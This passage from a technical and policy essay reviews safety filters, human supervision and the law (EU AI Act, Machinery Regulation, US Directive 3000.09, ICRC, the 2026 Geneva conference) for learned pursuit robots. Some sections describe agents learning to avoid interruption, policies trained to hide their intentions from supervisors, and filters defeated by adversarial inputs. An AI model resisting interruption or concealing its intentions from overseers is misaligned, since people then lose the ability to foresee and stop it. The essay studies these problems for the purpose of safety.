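Even a 2 per cent miss rate can be too high, because it applies to each hazardous command. A policy that keeps steering the robot into a wall issues a hazardous command at every step. If the filter's errors were independent, it would let at least one of 50 such commands through with a probability of 64 per cent. Errors in nearly identical situations are probably not independent, so the filter may stop all 50 or none. The calibration also used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to actions chosen by a planner.

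Unnecessary overrides can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may be hit from behind, so testers should count unnecessary overrides as well as missed hazards.

### When the world model is wrong

The filter's second step relies on a prediction, which may be wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn that latent filters can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. They therefore also measure the world model's uncertainty by how much several prediction networks disagree. They set a threshold by conformal calibration and make the filter avoid situations where the uncertainty exceeds it.

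Such networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a simulated road with a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed there, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction $\hat z_t$ with the latent $z_t$ that the encoder produces when the next image arrives. The recent errors $\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$ determine a radius $q$, and the filter uses the worst value within that distance of its next prediction:

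$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q} V(z).$$

When predictions are accurate, $q$ is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, prediction errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup steered the car away in time.

Another experiment ran 480 trials on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without a filter. In ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When images reached the world model ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second, the next-best filter prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Because the movements were replays, no policy responded to the interventions. A simulation did use a camera-based policy, and the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under changed conditions,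 the arm completed the most tasks with the new filter. It had the fewest failures in those conditions with the uncertainty-based filter, but it often stalled.

The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. It also responds only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late for a sudden hazard. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings used on the real arm, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75 per cent of ten-second runs, the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 56 per cent of steps. The evidence for this filter therefore comes almost entirely from its trials.

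### Trials on a humanoid robot

In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) compared safety filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. A simple hand-written rule told the robot to walk towards a target, and the filter could replace the commanded speeds and turning rate. The robot's own walking controller then moved its legs. Li trained the filters in simulation, tested them on the robot, and retrained them on 157 recordings of the robot under remote control. Each test on the robot used the same ten arrangements, with a blue bin in the robot's path.

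| Filter's sensors | Runs with collisions in simulation | Real collisions before retraining | Real collisions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 18% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The simulation ranked the filters correctly but greatly underestimated how often the camera-only filter would fail on the real robot. Retraining helped, but with that filter the robot still hit the bin in half its runs. Adding a world model that predicted the next latent reduced collisions to four in ten runs, but made no difference to the other two filters after retraining. One collision in ten runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 39 per cent, so the trials cannot show whether using both sensors is better than using the scanner alone.

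The filters also did not keep the distance they were trained to keep. Li defined failure as coming within 1 metre of an obstacle, but the best filter's closest approach on the real robot averaged 0.68 metres from the centre of the bin. Its low collision count depended on the generous 1-metre margin. All the trials used one type of stationary obstacle, so they provide little evidence of how the filters would perform around a moving person.

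### What a filter can promise when an opponent also acts

An opponent can make a recoverable state unrecoverable. As in the search for failures, the value must then assume the evader's most dangerous command $u^{\text{e}}$, but now the robot can also choose its own safest command:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{u^{\text{e}}}\, V\big(f(s,u,u^{\text{e}})\big)\Big\}.$$

Li's general definition includes a worst-case disturbance that could represent an opponent, but the trained filters leave it out. The world models in the other latent filters also predict what is likely to happen next, not the worst an opponent could do. None of these studies tested a filter against an opponent trying to cause a failure.

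Since a person can run into a stationary robot, the most a filter could promise for the pursuit robot of Bajcsy and colleagues is that it will be standing still when contact happens, and only if the person's top speed and the robot's braking are known. Suppose the robot moves at speed $v$, slows at $a$ and reacts after a delay $\tau$, while the person runs straight at it at $v_{\text{e}}$. The filter must begin to brake when the gap between them is still

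$$D = \tau\,(v+v_{\text{e}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{v\,v_{\text{e}}}{a}.$$

At the Berkeley speeds of 3 metres per second for the robot and 2.5 for the person, with the policy's delay of 0.2 seconds and an assumed deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the required gap $D$ is 5.1 metres. The simulated chases began 2 to 6 metres apart, so the filter would usually prevent the robot from running at full speed. At the capture distance of 0.89 metres, it could allow a speed of only about 0.35 metres per second. A filter that assumed the person would stand still could wait until the gap was 2.1 metres, but its safety guarantee would not hold if the person ran towards the robot.

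The formula also has to account for people the robot cannot see. If someone could step out from behind a hedge 3 metres ahead, the formula limits the robot to about 1.9 metres per second, even if nobody is there.

The filter's guarantee also depends on measuring distance correctly. The printed umbrella from Xie and colleagues caused errors in a drone's tracking of the person it was following, and a filter that used the same tracker would accept the same dangerous commands. An independent distance sensor would be less vulnerable to this attack.

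An evader who knows a cautious filter's rule can also exploit it by stepping towards the robot, making it brake, and running off while it is standing still. The pursuit then fails even though the filter worked as intended. An adversary trained against the filtered robot should therefore be rewarded for causing needless stops as well as dangerous contact, and the tester should report the two separately.

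## What a human supervisor can foresee and stop

A safety filter can react in milliseconds, but people still decide whether a chase should start, whom the robot may follow and when the chase has to end. A supervisor can approve each action before the robot takes it, watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or set limits beforehand and let the robot act on its own within them.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

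It is impractical for a supervisor to approve each action in a chase. Bajcsy and colleagues' four-legged robot chooses a speed and turning rate five times a second, so at 3 metres per second it moves 0.6 metres between decisions. If a supervisor took one second to approve a command, the robot would travel 3 metres while still following the previous one. If it stood still during that second, a person running away at 2.5 metres per second would get 2.5 metres farther away with each approval.

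The supervisor could instead approve something larger, such as a target or a 20-second chase. One approval then covers 100 commands, so the supervisor has to foresee roughly what the robot will do. The supervisor also has to understand the situation correctly. When van Hamersveld and colleagues' drone chased the wrong object, its operators had made the same mistake as its detector, so asking them to confirm the target would probably not have helped.

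A supervisor watching a robot doesn't have to keep up with every command, but must notice a problem, decide what to do and act before it is too late. Limits on area, speed and duration don't depend on anyone's reactions, but they require more foresight because whoever sets them has to judge in advance every situation that could arise within them.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The distance a robot covers before a remote supervisor can stop it is

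$$x = v\,(\tau_{\text{video}} + \tau_{\text{person}} + \tau_{\text{radio}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $a$ its deceleration, and the three delays are the time the picture takes to arrive, the time the person takes to respond, and the time the stop command takes to reach the robot.

Most measurements of human response time come from driving. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) reviewed braking studies and estimated about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and 1.5 seconds for those surprised by something entering their path. Taking over from an automated car takes longer. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. In the simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers under no time pressure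 took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

The table applies these times to a robot moving at 3 metres per second, assuming that the two links together take 0.3 seconds and that the robot decelerates at 3 metres per second squared. The last column gives the gap needed for the robot to stop by the time a person running towards it at 2.5 metres per second reaches it.

| Supervisor | Response time | Distance travelled by the robot | Gap needed if the person approaches |
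|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to stop the robot | 0.7 s | 4.5 m | 9.5 m |
| Watches, but is surprised | 1.5 s | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| Responds like an average driver taking over | 2.7 s | 10.5 m | 20.5 m |

The simulated Berkeley chases began 2 to 6 metres apart. Only the supervisor who expects to stop the robot could do so before it reached a stationary person, and only from the longer starting distances. At the capture distance of 0.89 metres, the robot would reach the person before the picture could reach the supervisor and the command could come back. A thumb already on a stop button may be somewhat quicker than a driver's foot, but not by enough to change these results much. The surprised supervisor could stop the robot within 2 metres only if it were moving at about 1 metre per second or slower.

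The links can cause delays much longer than 0.3 seconds. Sending video and a command through a geostationary satellite takes nearly half a second because of the distance alone, and compressing and decoding the images adds more time. *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007) reports that when the delay exceeds about a second, people steering a robot tend to move it a little, wait for the picture, and then move it again. Supervisors can't use this method when a robot is chasing someone.

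A supervisor may also fail to respond despite having enough time. In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which would have given an attentive driver ample time to respond. The safety driver was looking away until about one second before the collision. This kind of monitoring is hard to sustain. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a clock-like display for rare jumps of its hand missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

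### What a supervisor needs in order to predict a policy

Mica Endsley divides *situation awareness* into perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor relies on projection to stop a robot in time. If the robot has learned to pursue targets, the supervisor needs to know which target it has, what it can sense, and how it has behaved in similar situations.

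A live camera picture gives a supervisor only part of the information needed to predict what the robot will do. It may show a person clearly even though the robot's detector has lost them, or show two people without indicating which one the robot is following. A supervisor would know more if the display also included a box around the current target and the time since its last detection.

A supervisor can also learn from the robot's motion. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

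Their mathematical model assumes that observers expect efficient paths. In a simplified form, with all goals equally likely at first, the probability that an observer assigns to goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\Delta(G)}}{\sum_{G'} e^{-\beta\,\Delta(G')}}.$$

Here $\Delta(G)$ is the length of the detour if $G$ is the goal, which equals the distance covered so far plus the shortest remaining distance to $G$, minus the shortest distance from the start to $G$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the path to be efficient.

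Suppose two people stand 6 metres ahead of a robot, one 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right, and the robot is trying to reach the person on the left. Let $\beta$ be 5 per metre. The table compares three ways the robot could travel the first metre.

| First metre | Observer's probability for the left-hand person | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards that person | 76% | none |
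| Swings out to the left at 45 degrees | 92% | 12 cm |
| Straight ahead, between the two people | 50% | 6 cm |

The direct path is the most predictable, but the path that swings outward is more legible. Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of different motions and asked them to stop the video once they knew the goal. The legible motions revealed it sooner. But a pursuer that shows a supervisor which target it has chosen also warns the target, and in this example the robot loses 6 centimetres if it hides its choice.

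### Experiments with explanations

Researchers have tried to help people understand learned policies by adding explanations. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. A *policy summary* is a short selection of recorded situations from which people can learn how the policy behaves.

A summary has to leave out nearly everything, so the choice of situations matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give each state an importance

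$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the policy is estimated to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a pursuer's options at one moment are worth 10, 9.8 and 9.7, the importance is 0.3, and a summary can omit that moment. If they range from 10 to −40 because one of them leads into a tree, the importance is 50. The formula can only find dangers that the policy's own estimates reflect. The Berkeley policy trained in a world without trees, so its estimates would not show that a tree ahead matters.

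In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people to describe how an agent in a simple strategy game made its decisions. Each participant received saliency maps, bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only those who received both understood the agent significantly better than those who received neither.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared summaries of agents that had learned to play Pac-Man. People who watched important situations did better than those who watched randomly chosen ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases.

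Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tested whether people could spot a policy that relied on the wrong information. They trained some agents on game images with extra pixels that gave away the right action, so these agents learned to rely on those pixels. With video alone, 48 per cent of participants correctly chose the agent trained without the hint as the more robust one. With saliency maps, 58 per cent did, a difference of only three people among the 31 participants.

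*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to studying how a supervisor decides when to intervene. Participants who saw the states in which the choice of action was especially important, by the policy's own estimate, made better decisions about whether to use the policy and when to take control from it.

A precise description of a robot's rules may be no easier to judge than its behaviour. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked people whether a set of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants scored 45 per cent on average. They tended to accept rules as valid even when the rules were not, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

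| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Improvement only with both types of explanation |
| Huber and colleagues | About 130 | Important situations helped; saliency maps mostly did not |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 31 | Correct choices rose from 48 to 58 per cent |
| Siu and colleagues | 62 | 45 per cent of judgements correct |

All four studies in the table used games or simulated grids, and no participant had to stop a moving machine, so the results probably overstate how well a supervisor would do with only a second or two to act. Explanations could also mislead a supervisor of the Berkeley robot. Its policy receives the detector's position estimates instead of images, so a saliency map of the camera picture would explain the detector's output but not the policy's choice of direction.

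For pursuit, explanations are more promising before a chase than during one. A supervisor could watch selected recordings, including failures against different evaders, predict what the robot will do next in each, and then see what it did. Testers could then score the supervisor's predictions on recordings the supervisor has not seen. This would measure the supervisor's understanding of the policy more directly than a questionnaire about how clear the explanation seemed.

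### Too much trust and too many alarms

A supervisor may have the right information and still not use it. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then staged a fire alarm with smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot during the alarm, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Seeing a robot fail therefore does not always stop people from relying on it.

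Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Participants judged texts and answered questions, so the experiments don't measure how strong the effect would be with a robot.

When there are too many alarms, staff can't give each one their full attention. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive-care units over 31 days. They checked more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms and found that nearly 90 per cent were false.

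Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms to be true. The pursuit monitor in the earlier example raises an alarm for 99 of 100 collisions, but only one in six of its alarms is real. A supervisor who responded to one alarm in six, without being able to tell which were real, would act on only about 16 of those 99, so the monitor and supervisor together would miss over 80 per cent of collisions.

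An automatic stop would respond to every alarm, including false ones, so it would end many chases unnecessarily. Testers therefore need to measure the monitor and the supervisor together, with a realistic number of false alarms and sessions long enough for the supervisor's attention to fade.

### Unpredictable to the evader, predictable to the supervisor

A robot chasing someone sometimes does better by being unpredictable. Suppose a person is behind a wide tree and the robot can go round either side. The robot catches the person if it picks the side they run to, and otherwise they escape. If it always goes left, anyone who has noticed can escape by running to the other side. Its best strategy is to choose between the sides with equal probability, so even a supervisor who knows the policy perfectly can predict its choice only half the time.

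Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, show that training can push an agent in either direction. They add to the agent's reward a term for how much its actions reveal about its goal:

$$J' = J + \kappa\, I(A; G \mid S).$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary expected reward and $I(A;G\mid S)$ measures how much an observer who knows the state $S$ can learn about the goal $G$ from the action $A$. A positive $\kappa$ makes the agent reveal its goal, and a negative one makes it hide it. Someone watching only the robot's movements has the same information as the opponent, so a robot that hides its goal from the opponent also hides it from that person.

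A private display could separate the two. The robot would draw its choice at random, show it on the supervisor's screen, and only then act. This works for slow choices, such as which building to search first. In a close chase, the surprised supervisor in the earlier table needs 1.8 seconds to react, including link delays, and the robot makes nine decisions in that time. It would have to commit to its displayed plan for all nine, while the evader could move 4.5 metres. If the robot can still change its plan, the display is only a forecast.

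The display also has to show the plan that will control the robot's movements. The Berkeley robot has no such plan, since its intent estimate describes the evader. Developers could train a second network to forecast the robot's path, but they would need to test it against evaders that try to make the forecast wrong.

Limits work better because they don't require anyone to predict the robot's choices. A robot at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 60 metres after 20 seconds. If its software reliably keeps it inside a fenced area 15 metres in radius, a supervisor can be sure that nobody outside the fence is in danger, whichever way the robot turns. To stay inside, the robot has to leave 1.5 metres for braking, another 0.6 metres in case its last decision came just before the limit, and an allowance for errors in its position estimate.

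A limit on duration can also protect against a lost radio link. If the robot needs a new permission every half second to keep moving, it travels up to 1.5 metres after the link fails before it starts braking, and 1.5 metres more before it stops.

Speed limits interfere with the task more than other limits do. At 1 metre per second, the robot has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 3 metres per second, and a supervisor can stop it over a much shorter distance, but it can't catch anyone who runs. A robot that only has to keep a person in view from far away could work more easily under such limits.

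All of these arrangements need a reliable stop button, which helps only if someone presses it early enough. The stop signal should not pass through the learned policy or depend on the camera, and it should leave the robot in a safe state. A legged robot can lower itself to the ground, but a drone falls if its motors are cut. Testers need to measure the stop's failure rate separately, including at full speed and with a failing link.

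Stopping a robot during training can also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that some reinforcement-learning methods can learn to avoid being interrupted, while others, including the common method Q-learning, can eventually learn the same behavior they would have learned without interruptions. A policy frozen before use no longer learns, so stopping the robot then cannot have this effect.

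In close pursuit, a private display doesn't solve the problem, and a stop works only at a distance. Limits can make the possible harm predictable even when the motion isn't, but they do little to protect a person inside the fence.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people in charge must be able to detect unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", which probably cannot mean switching off the engine if the system is flying a fixed-wing aircraft.

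The article also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A person who is aware of this tendency may still be unable to resist it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert named Walter who complains that many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

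Oversight is only one of several requirements. The others include risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and robustness, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. Article 14 sets no maximum response time and no minimum share of failures that a supervisor must catch, so a manufacturer could provide a working stop button without showing that anyone can press it in time.

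None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason is that technical standards were late.

The same regulation changed the rules for machinery, which would probably include a civilian pursuit robot on the ground. Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the actual protection will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Drones fall under aviation law, where the change is narrower. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles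 2 and 3*, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes further rules.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to the corrected dates published by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Under its annex of safety requirements, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A robot that follows a person wherever they run has no defined movement space unless its manufacturer sets one.

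The annex also describes a supervisor's role for autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor watches the machine, which is restricted to a limited area, and may remotely start it, stop it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must receive warning of dangerous situations that require intervention.

The regulation is less clear about which learned systems it covers. According to a European Parliament summary, safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour need assessment by an independent body. But the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of that behaviour, as the certification company Intertek (2025) notes. The term could cover any behaviour that came from machine learning, even in a network with frozen weights, which an engineer might assume does not evolve. Intertek warns that the term covers more than many technologists expect.

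The independent assessment applies to parts that perform safety functions. A learned filter that stops the robot near people would fit that description better than a policy that drives the robot toward them. The policy could therefore face a less demanding assessment than the filter, even though it creates the danger the filter is meant to limit. The manufacturer still has to assess the risks of the whole machine.

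### What the rules for weapons require

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The most specific published testing requirements for these systems come from the United States. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

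The directive requires realistic tests showing that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries taking realistic countermeasures. Testing a pursuer only against the evader it trained with would not meet that requirement. The weapon must also complete its task within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. Operators need controls that are easy to understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or specify how many adversaries a weapon must be tested against.

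The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants stricter rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. A sensor triggers the attack when something matches a general target profile, such as a vehicle's shape or heat. This definition would include an interceptor drone that chose its own target, but not a robot that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target chosen in advance.

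The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all others, it proposes limiting the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, allowing use only where civilians are absent, and requiring effective supervision with a way to deactivate the weapon in time. If nobody can intervene, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

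These proposals follow from the ICRC's view of what a commander must know. The commander can't choose the exact target, time or place of each strike, so before activating the weapon they must judge whether every strike it could make in the area and period of operation would be lawful. Tight limits reduce the number of possible strikes. The set of possible strikes resembles the reachable set in a proof of safety, but a commander must also consider legal facts that equations of motion don't contain, such as whether a soldier has surrendered.

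A low failure rate would not fully satisfy that standard, because trials can show that failures are rare without showing which strike will fail. The ICRC doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms when the predictions are probability distributions. Yet it also asks for reliability and accuracy, which testers can only estimate statistically. The paper gives no figure for how predictable a weapon must be, so two reviewers could disagree about the same weapon.

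A frozen policy avoids the ICRC's objection that machine learning could change how a weapon behaves after activation, but not its objection that nobody may be able to explain the policy's output. The ICRC also considers a new legal review necessary when a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. Similarly, testers have to start counting trials again when a policy is retrained.

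| Rule or proposal | Evidence it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, and not directly to machinery |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Operation within a defined task and space; independent assessment of some learned safety components | Applies from 20 January 2027; further AI requirements due by August 2028 |
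| US Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests against adaptive adversaries; compliance with limits on time and area | US policy, revised in January 2023 |
| ICRC proposal | Effects that people can understand, predict and explain; a new review after relevant changes | Proposal for a treaty |

Supporters of such limits often ask for *meaningful human control*, a term with no agreed technical definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do. If a supervisor has a stop button but doesn't understand the policy, the second condition is met only if someone else in the chain of design and command satisfies it.

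### The November 2026 conference

Countries had a chance to begin negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

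Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold openly criticizes the outcome, but JURIST reports the same result.

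The final wording doesn't commit states to any standard of predictability or testing. The experts could still propose one, but adopting it under the convention would again require consensus.

### Arguments over stricter limits

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding agreement. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Most of the participating governments argued that existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The ICRC adds that states interpret existing rules differently, and that patterns of development and use may become hard to reverse.

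States have also acted early before, banning blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. They banned anti-personnel mines only after years of harm, when weaker restrictions had proved insufficient. The ICRC treats mines as simple autonomous weapons because a person or vehicle triggers them without any further decision by the user. A modern pursuit robot is far more selective than a mine, but it can also search for its target.

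The ICRC (2019) pointed out that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already require human supervision, predictability and limits on operation. It would be odd to require less of a weapon, especially since, unlike a factory robot, it will face an enemy trying to deceive it. One reply is that civilian engineers can usually reduce uncertainty by fencing off the robot or slowing it down, while an armed force may believe the same limits would make it lose.

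Russia argues that existing law governs these weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the same convention, it had argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate. That is a reasonable argument against banning all autonomy, but a weaker one against requiring evidence, since a government that believes its weapon is more accurate should be able to show this in tests against opponents that adapt.

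The hardest disagreement is about unpredictability itself. An interceptor whose manoeuvres surprise an incoming missile may be safer for the people it protects than one the attacker can anticipate, but a ban on every unpredictable movement would rule it out. The ICRC's wording concerns a weapon's functioning and effects, which leaves room to distinguish the interceptor's exact movements from the limits on its operation. A commander may not know which way it will turn, but can know that it attacks only missiles, stays within a given area and disables itself after a set time. Whether people can "sufficiently" predict such a weapon, as the condition requires, depends on how states define that word.

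Supporters and opponents also disagree about the outcome in Geneva. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussions. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. That would avoid a veto, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia might well stay out.
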